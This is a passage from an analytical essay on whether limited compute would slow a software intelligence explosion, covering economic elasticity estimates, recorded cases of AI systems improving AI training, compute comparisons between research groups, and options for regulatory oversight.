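Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Limited compute would then have little effect on the early stages of an explosion and might slow it only after research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. This is a demanding definition of an explosion, since such a rise equals about five years of recent progress.

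The weakest step is the claim that low ceilings are implausible. Davidson finds a ceiling below ten hard to believe and one below 30 somewhat hard to believe, based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. Someone who thinks experiments are a hard limit would disagree. Forethought describes the piece as a rough research note and says that more research could change its conclusion.

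### Estimates from four AI developers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the borrowed estimates with one based on data from AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

In their model, algorithms improve at the rate:

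improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of existing algorithms, and F is research effort, which the production function calculates from labour and compute. The constant θ sets the overall productivity of research. A lower φ means improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work at once.

If the elasticity is above 1, a software explosion requires φ + λ to be greater than 1, which earlier research found possible. If the elasticity is below 1, φ alone must be greater than 1. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

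The elasticity estimate is based on how developers reacted to prices. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A developer that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using much more compute per person. If compute became ten times cheaper relative to pay, a developer would use about 380 times as much compute per person with an elasticity of 2.58, and no more than before with an elasticity of zero.

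When Whitfill and Wu used research compute as the input, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a developer could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it used for training. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

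The two versions give different results because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. A developer whose research compute grows tenfold while its training runs grow a hundredfold can run only a tenth as many experiments at full scale. Over the decade, developers devoted a growing share of their research spending to compute. If compute is the input, that share grew as the input became cheaper, as one expects with substitutes. Treating experiments as the input means the share grew as the input became more expensive, as one expects when nothing can replace it.

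Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data:

| Data | Elasticity with compute | Elasticity with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Excluding 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute price calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but two estimates in the first column are much less favourable to an explosion. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. The estimate in the last row is 0.89, and a value just below 1 makes labour and compute mild complements. It corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, which is inside Forethought's preferred range and implies a ceiling of about 325 times today's pace.

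Much of the data is guesswork. The headcounts include staff who do no research. Pay figures for many company-years come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most developers' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

This assumption is especially damaging to the second estimate, as they acknowledge, because it holds the number of frontier experiments constant at every company in every year. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the nearly perfect fit is weak evidence for the model.

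The assumption also implies that OpenAI's research in 2023 and 2024 used only about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would have cost roughly $30 million. This is implausible, since OpenAI reportedly spent about $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. An error of the same proportion every year would not affect the estimated elasticity, but an error that changed along with prices would.

The method also assumes that developers chose the cheapest mix of people and chips each year. Companies growing this fast may not manage that, since they can't hire and train good researchers quickly and they get discounts for buying chips in bulk. Whitfill and Wu also treat all labour as equal in quality, so their estimates can't show whether smarter or faster researchers would need fewer experiments.

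The first version is harder to defend than the second. If compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should have barely changed the result, but it changed the result greatly. The second version may also be wrong, and the study can't show which is closer to the truth.

### What past growth in compute implies

The history of AI research provides a rougher test. By one estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model that started the deep learning boom. The number of people working on frontier AI grew by only three or four orders of magnitude, so compute per researcher rose by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

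If compute and labour were strong complements, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago. The production function implies that the ratio of spending on compute to spending on labour changes in proportion to (K/L)^ρ. With ρ at −0.4, this ratio should have fallen by a factor of 40 to 100, and with ρ at −0.2, by a factor of 6 to 10. But AI developers now spend more on compute relative to pay than they used to, and they still want more compute. So the simplest form of the model with a ρ of −0.4 looks wrong.

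Defenders of the limit can again count near-frontier experiments instead of compute. The number of such experiments probably fell slightly over the decade, while the supply of useful labour, after allowing for duplicated effort, may have grown only about tenfold. A ρ of −0.4 would then make experiments scarce without making extra researchers useless, which fits what developers report. It would also explain why compute budgets are growing, because a developer must spend more each year to run the same number of full-scale experiments.

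A thought experiment raises a difficulty for this version too. Imagine a company with OpenAI's chips, but whose researchers think ten times more slowly than OpenAI's and are only as good as its median employee. That company would surely make much slower progress. If labour matters that much below today's level of speed and skill, it would be odd if it stopped mattering just above that level. The best reply is that researchers today complain of too little compute, whereas the slow company's researchers would not, because they couldn't keep their existing chips busy.

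### Newer estimates

Whitfill and Wu were also among the nine researchers who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* in September 2026, which calls their 2025 findings inconclusive. It asks instead how much each improvement in AI speeds up the research that produces the next one. AI progress can keep accelerating, with no growth in chips or staff, if:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

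Cunningham and colleagues put the first number at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The second number must then be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so a model that scores one point higher has to raise research effort by at least about 15%. They estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. The models had improved by 16 points over the same period, which implies a gain of about 9% a point. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect the gain per point to be increasing.

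The gap between 9% and 15% is small given how uncertain the inputs are. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% gain exceeds.

Their model also suggests a way to check this against spending. If a developer divides its budget efficiently, the gain in research effort per point equals the share of R&D spending that goes on running machine researchers, multiplied by a factor of about 0.15 to 0.3. That share would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold. Developers don't publish the share, and the factor comes from old data on other tasks, so this check is at best a rough guide.

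Chan and colleagues estimate how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. Progress accelerates after full automation only if this number is greater than 1. Their central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, though two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1. If the central estimates are right and there is no other bottleneck, AI progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half.

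Ho and Whitfill (2025) made these estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and also calculated what happens when chips are scarce. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input and labour for one-third, adding labour alone gives only about a third of the return. That cuts the estimates from 1.2 to 0.4 and from 1.9 to about 0.6, so progress would slow down. It would slow even with an elasticity of 1, where the production function has no ceiling.

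Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also assume an elasticity of 1 but are much more optimistic. They give about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. Their median return is 1.2. They start from a measured 1.4, raise it to 4 to allow for more capable models and for improvements made after the main phase of training, and then apply several reductions, including a cut from 4 to only 3 because experimental compute would stop growing.

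With a threefold cut instead, that step would give about 1.3, and their next correction alone would bring it to 0.75. Their central case for acceleration therefore depends on compute being a modest part of research input. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers thought they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies a weight on compute of only about 0.2. If the weight were two-thirds, the same cut would slow them by almost 80%. The weight on compute could therefore decide the outcome by itself, although ρ has received more attention.

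Research can also stall on tasks that AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, some of which only humans can perform. Better technology lets each chip do more of the automated work and also shrinks the human-only share. Running more copies of the same model doesn't help with the tasks it can't do, so a developer also needs more capable models. The paper leaves experimental compute to later research.

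Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and many universities, call the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that a software explosion can't happen if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and nobody outside the developers knows whether they have to.

A developer could find out by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, as Ho and Whitfill propose for compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

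### What each case means for access

If two groups have the same software but one has ten times as many chips, that group can run ten times as many machine researchers and ten times as many experiments. The production function then gives it ten times the research effort, whatever the elasticity of substitution between the two.

Duplicated work slightly narrows the advantage of having more compute. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord models AI labour as compute multiplied by the software's efficiency, so the rate of improvement is proportional to compute raised to the power λ. If λ is 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, ten times the chips gives about four times the rate of progress.

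The elasticity matters when the smaller group has better software. The table shows how many times as many researchers per chip as its rival the smaller group must run to match a rival with ten times the chips. It assumes that each group divides its chips optimally between researchers and experiments, and that with the larger group's software, running researchers on a chip is worth as much as running experiments on it.

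| How easily researchers replace experiments | Software advantage needed |
|---|---|
| Perfectly | 10 times |
| Elasticity of 1 (ρ = 0) | 100 times |
| Elasticity of 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | About 440 times |
| Elasticity of 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | About 110,000 times |
| Elasticity of 0.5 (ρ = −1) | No advantage is enough |

Algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a hundredfold lead is worth about four years of progress and a 110,000-fold lead more than ten. If Epoch AI's manufacturing figure applies to AI research, then a group with few chips has almost no chance of catching up through cheap machine labour. Even with a figure in Forethought's range, the group would need an exceptional lead in software.

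A small group's prospects are much better if the same software also reduces the computing that experiments need. A tenfold improvement in both is enough to match the larger group at any elasticity. A small group would therefore gain more from learning to predict the behaviour of large models from small ones than from running more copies of its researchers. Developers can already make some such predictions from very small training runs, though it is unclear how far the method extends to new kinds of algorithm.

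The larger group can also learn how the better software works from publications, departing staff or its own research, and run it on ten times as many chips. To keep its advantage in software, a small group would have to keep its methods secret or find new ones faster than its rival could copy them.

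## Recorded cases of AI doing AI research on large and small budgets

A small group with unusually good software could in principle keep up with a much larger one. Several projects since 2025 give some idea of how much AI systems can improve AI software, and what it costs. The biggest measured gains are on small models. The best-documented gain on a frontier model is a 1% cut in training time at Google.

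### Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini models. It writes many versions of a program, tests them automatically and builds on the ones that score best.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training. This made the kernel that does the multiplications, a short program that runs directly on the chip, 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve reduced the time needed for this kind of work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. It also made one version of FlashAttention, a kernel that many language models use, up to 32.5% faster.

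Making a kernel 23% faster cuts its running time by about 19%. If that reduced total training time by only 1%, the kernel must have accounted for about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5%.

Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so AlphaEvolve's 1% saving was equivalent to roughly three days of ordinary progress. But the improvement clearly worked at full scale, because a faster kernel does the same calculation in less time without changing what the model learns.

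A Gemini-powered system made Gemini cheaper to train, a real but tiny case of AI improving its own line of models. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described further algorithms in use across critical parts of Google's infrastructure.

### Anthropic's automated research

Anthropic's agents did much better than people on an AI safety research problem, how a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, in work that cost $18,000 in compute. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week, and the agents reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours.

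If the two researchers worked 80 hours between them, they gained more per hour than the agents did, though the first points on such a scale are probably the easiest to gain. The agents' advantage was that their hours were cheap and many agents could work at once. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but Anthropic acknowledges that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

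Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against reading these results as real-world training speed-ups, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. AlphaEvolve started from code that Google's engineers had already optimised, which helps explain why its gains look so small in comparison.

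Choosing what to try next seems to be harder for the models. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, models did better only about 20% of the time.

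By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from zero in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* (2026). "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. In about 90% of R&D, Claude did large parts of the work under closer direction. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering.

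These shares do not translate directly into speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, Claude would have to do 90% of the work instantly. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, with human review becoming a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code.

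### "Closing the loop"

Anthropic calls reaching recursive self-improvement "closing the loop". Mowshowitz sees this as the core of the business plan in the company's prospectus, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop.

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, explained part of the plan in a November 2026 video for investors, which Willison transcribed. Anthropic tracks its effective compute and calls each gain in efficiency a "compute multiplier". With a fourfold multiplier, a model that used to need 100 units of computing needs 25. A fourfold and a 1.5-fold multiplier combine to make a sixfold one. Brown expects Claude to find multipliers entirely by itself as Anthropic approaches recursive self-improvement, which would mean finding them faster and faster.

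Brown's most concrete example was the engineering work of moving Claude to a new family of chips, which used to take dozens of engineers several months. In 2026 Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. This gives Anthropic another chip supplier during a shortage, and so more physical computing power, but it is not a discovery about how to train better models. Brown was also trying to sell shares, and an investor would want to know how large a multiplier Claude has found without help.

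OpenAI has been less specific. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a post in December 2025 describing recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it. The share of OpenAI's research compute going to coding inference has risen 100-fold, but this measures how much the company uses its agents, not what they have discovered.

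### Research on a single GPU

Automated AI experiments can run on a single GPU. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a small program in which an AI agent tries to improve how a language model is trained on one GPU (Karpathy, 2026). The user writes instructions in plain language and does not edit the code. The agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improves and discards it if not, then repeats the process.

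Karpathy left the agent running for two days. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training (Fortune, 2026). The same changes made training 11% faster on a larger but still fairly small model. At five minutes each, 700 experiments would take about 58 hours on one chip. That is slightly more than two days, so some runs may have ended early or Karpathy may have used more than one chip. Renting an H100 for 58 hours would cost about $170 at the November 2026 price, plus the fees for the agent's model.

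In *Auto-research*, the blogger adlrocha describes another session, which ran for 10.5 hours on one H100 and cost about $31 in chip time. The agent reduced the model's prediction error by 2.82%. Its biggest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Smaller batches help in a five-minute run because they allow more updates in that time, but this result is poor guidance for a run that lasts months. The agent also found that one component lacked a standard safeguard against overfitting, an omission the code's skilled maintainers had missed. Fixing that kind of omission is more likely to help larger models than halving the batch size is.

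adlrocha notes that results don't transfer between machines, by design, because the agent finds the best settings for one particular GPU and a fixed five minutes. Someone with a larger cluster could set different limits, but each experiment would then cost more. Testing 700 ideas for a day each on 1,000 chips would take 16.8 million chip-hours, or about $50 million.

Other small projects have measured output rather than improvement. A system called FARS produced 244 research hypotheses and 100 short papers at a rate of about one paper every two hours, according to BestHub's *Can Self‑Iterating AI Agents Run on a Single GPU?*. The number of papers is almost no evidence of progress in AI unless other researchers find the results useful.

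The start-ups Recursive Superintelligence and Inherent have raised $650 million and $50 million respectively to pursue self-improving AI, The Information reports. By comparison, Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World, or about $650 million every 12 days.

### Which gains reached frontier models

| Case | Resources | What the AI improved | Effect on a frontier model |
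|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Days of automated experiments | A kernel in Gemini's training | Training time fell by 1% |
| Anthropic's safety agents | $18,000 of compute | A way to supervise stronger models | Did not transfer cleanly |
| Mythos and AMD chips | Three days | The software that runs Claude | Claude runs on more kinds of chip |
| Karpathy's long run | About $170 of chip time | Training of a small model | None reported |
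| The 10.5-hour session | About $31 of chip time | Training of a small model | None reported |

In the two single-GPU cases, the agent ran on a large commercial model and its experiments improved a separate, much smaller one, so the agent itself got no better at research. A user who wanted a better agent had to wait for the commercial developer to release one.

Google and Anthropic own the models that do their AI research, so they can use the results to improve those same models. Their two frontier-scale results made the AI cheaper to train or easier to run, but not more intelligent. Those gains help the next model only if the company puts the savings into training or experiments.

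The recorded cases are therefore weak evidence that a cheap experiment can set off rapid self-improvement, but they don't rule it out. Hardly anyone outside the frontier developers can run full-scale tests of discoveries made on small models, so some of these discoveries might work at full scale without anyone knowing.

### Borrowing models from others

A group can use a frontier model without having built one. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and slightly wider than in October 2025.

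*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives about the same lag. On an index from the company Artificial Analysis, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60.

Open-weight models are further behind in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

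The gap between open and closed models can also look larger on long tasks. In an extended cyberattack exercise described in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Small differences at each step add up, which matters for research agents that have to work for days.

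On two tests of AI research, however, Kimi K3 is close to the leaders. The scores come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*:

| Model | PostTrainBench | MLS-Bench-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.4 | 49.9 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 36.6 | 48.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.6 | 46.2 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.4 | 35.5 |

Moonshot AI ran many of these tests itself and averaged its PostTrainBench results over only three runs, so differences of two or three points may mean little. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) agrees that Kimi K3 and the newer GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

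Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each index point raises research effort by about 9%, which compounds to a factor of two over 8 points. With an 8-point lag, a group using the best open-weight model would therefore get about half as much research from each person or agent as a group using the best closed model. This conversion is rough, and it ignores models that developers use internally before release.

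Groups can avoid the lag by renting a closed model, and they can also rent AlphaEvolve. Google offered it to selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and to everyone from July 2026. According to Google Cloud, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of its own models, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory has used it to write GPU kernels. These customers gained more than Google's own 1%, probably because their code had more room for improvement.

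The owner of a closed model can restrict what customers do with it. Anthropic has clamped down on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers. Distillation had brought in 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue, and Willison calculates that rivals spent more than half a billion dollars on it in the second quarter of 2026, which suggests that copying Claude's abilities is worth a lot to them. Users of an open-weight model don't risk losing access, because nobody can take the model back after release.

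### The hardware needed to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. This is because it consists largely of 896 specialised sub-networks, called "experts", and routes each token through 16 of them. Successive tokens use different experts, so the machine has to keep all of them in memory.

Most of the model's parameters take up 4 bits, or half a byte, each. If all 2.8 trillion did, they would need 1.4 terabytes. The actual total is 1.56 terabytes because some parts of the model use 16 bits per parameter and the 4-bit numbers need extra scaling factors.

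An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 20 of them just to hold the model. The four chips that a typical academic could use in 2024 would hold at most a fifth of it. AMD (2026) got Kimi K3 running on a single server with eight of its MI355X chips, each with about 309 gigabytes:

- The model takes up 205 gigabytes per chip, slightly more than an eighth of the total because every chip keeps its own copy of some parts.
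- That leaves 104 gigabytes per chip for the text the agents are working on.
- A million tokens of text take about 14.5 gigabytes per chip, so 64 agents with 50,000 tokens each need about 48 gigabytes.

AMD set up the server for as many as 64 streams of text at once but published no speeds. A rough limit follows from how fast the chips can read their memory. When 64 agents each write a token, they use about 68% of the experts between them, if each token's choice is independent:

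1 − (1 − 16/896)⁶⁴ = 0.68

Each chip must then read about 148 gigabytes of the model and 48 gigabytes of working text. At 8 terabytes per second, this takes about 0.025 seconds, so each agent can write at most about 40 tokens a second. An agent that writes 500,000 tokens in an eight-hour run needs only 17 a second. One server could plausibly support 64 research agents, with some capacity left for reading and delays between chips.

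Nvidia's B300 has about as much memory as the MI355X. Eight B300s cost $87 an hour at the November 2026 rent, or about $760,000 a year. If 64 agents share them, each agent costs $1.36 an hour. An organisation running only one agent would pay the full $87, so small users are much better off buying tokens from a company that serves many customers.

According to Northflank, Moonshot AI recommends a larger installation of 64 or more chips for serving customers and has not published a minimum. Sixty-four B300s would cost about $6 million a year. A start-up could afford that, and so could a large university that made the project a priority.

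### Four research groups compared

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many AI researchers different organisations could run. It rests on these assumptions:

- An eight-chip server has the computing power of about 20 H100s and runs 64 agents, so each agent uses 0.31 of an H100.
- Each agent also gets one H100 for experiments, as in the TasteVal comparison with human experts.
- The university group has four H100s and rents a closed model.
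- The national cluster is the size of Britain's Isambard-AI, about 5,400 chips, and works on nothing else.
- The start-up raises $650 million and spends it all on chips over two years. At $2.95 an hour, that rents about 12,500 H100s.
- The frontier developer has about 800,000 H100-equivalents for research, as OpenAI did at the end of 2025 after setting aside its final training runs.

The last column shows how long each group would need to run one large test, using all its experimental chips at 25% of their peak speed. The test uses 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the total used to train GPT-5.

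| Group | H100-equivalents | AI researchers | Left for experiments | Time for one large test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | 4 | 4 | 4 | 200 years |
| National cluster | 5,400 | 4,100 | 4,100 | 75 days |
| Start-up | 12,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 32 days |
| Frontier developer | 800,000 | 610,000 | 610,000 | 12 hours |

The national cluster and the start-up would have more researchers than most AI companies have employees, and could run many small experiments. With 4,100 chips, the national cluster could run about 1.2 million of Karpathy's five-minute experiments a day, but only five large tests a year, compared with about 60 a month for the frontier developer.

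A national cluster has plenty of computing for AI research if discoveries on small models carry over to large ones. But if each promising idea needs a large test, thousands of the cluster's AI agents would spend most of their time waiting for results.

The start-up could build its own model. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, one of K3's predecessors, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. At 25% of peak speed, a run of that size would take the start-up a month and use 6.4 million H100-hours, which would rent for about $19 million. The start-up would also have to develop the training method and data, which usually cost more than the final run. If it succeeded, it could use its model to improve the next one, as Google and Anthropic do. The university group could not do this, because it cannot train a model good enough to do research.

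Money also limits the university group. In the TasteVal study, an agent cost about $180 for a project that used up to 40 hours of chip time, or $4.50 an hour. At that rate, running four agents all year would cost about $158,000 in model fees, even if the university already owned the chips.

The number of agents is the least certain part of the table. If Anthropic spends $420 million a month on internal inference, as a hedge fund estimates, and pays about $2 per H100-hour, its 30,000 agents use nearly 10 H100-equivalents each, about 30 times the figure in the table. Anthropic's agents may use larger models or run other agents, and the spending also covers employees' other uses of Claude. At 10 H100-equivalents per agent, the frontier developer could run about 73,000 agents, the start-up 1,100 and the national cluster 490.

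The gap between the groups is the same either way. The frontier developer has 64 times the start-up's computing. If duplicated work reduces the benefit of extra computing as much as Davidson and Houlden assume, the developer would progress about 12 times as fast with equally good software.

### Oversight if only a few groups can do it

If self-improvement needs many large tests, governments can concentrate on a small number of very large data centres. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to fill at most 200 sites of 100,000 or more, and the real number of such sites is certainly much lower. A rule for sites of that size would cover the frontier developer in the table but not the start-up, the national cluster or the university.

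Anthropic's forecast supports this approach. The company expects that once AI can do all AI research, the pace of that research will depend on how much computing is available and how quickly the AI finds ways to use it more efficiently. Inspectors who knew how much computing a developer had, and how much of it was running research agents, would then know roughly how fast its research could go.

However, a developer could avoid a rule based on the size of a site by spreading its agents across sites that each fall below the limit. Counting all the computing that one customer uses would prevent this, but cloud companies would have to report their customers' rentals.

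### Oversight if many groups can do it

The first argument against a fixed limit is that it quickly goes out of date. If algorithms keep improving at the present pace, in two years a group will need only 11,000 H100-equivalents to do what takes 100,000 today. A regulator could lower the limit, but a limit of 1,000 might apply to thousands of sites, most of them unrelated to self-improving AI.

Open-weight models make oversight harder. Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can run research agents without a developer monitoring them, and Semafor points out that users can remove such a model's safeguards. If a small group got self-improvement to work on small models, rules for large computing sites would not cover it.

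Even large projects may be hard to check. Anthropic argues that training runs use general-purpose equipment and are much easier to hide than missile silos. A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide, but an inspector outside the building can't tell whether the chips are serving customers or training a successor model.

For now the evidence fits the first view better. No group with a small budget has publicly shown a gain that carried over to a frontier model, and almost no one can run the large tests that would settle the question. But the advantage shrinks over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the start-up could match the frontier developer's present research capacity in just under four years with the chips it has now, provided it learned the better algorithms. Rules for large sites would probably help for a few years and then have to change.

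### Proposals in the United States

The proposals from US developers mostly assume that only a few organisations matter. Anthropic says it would slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did too and each could verify that the others had stopped. Meeting these conditions is hard with a handful of companies in several countries, and would be close to impossible with hundreds of capable groups.

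In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all supported the idea of slowing down AI development, while President Trump and other technology leaders opposed it, according to ABC News. Anthropic is unlikely to slow down first. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as ruling out a slowdown that the rest of the industry doesn't join, and a company that expects to lose unless it builds self-improving AI has a strong reason to keep going.

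Anthropic has also urged developers to regularly publish how much of their research AI does, using a shared public method. AI's share of Anthropic's own research rose from zero to 26% in six months, a change regulators would want to hear about early. Anthropic has also agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Both measures could be in place long before any treaty, and neither requires counting chips.

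They cover only developers who cooperate. A start-up running a downloaded model on rented chips would publish nothing and have no evaluators. The cloud company would know how many chips it had rented out, and might be the only outsider able to notice.
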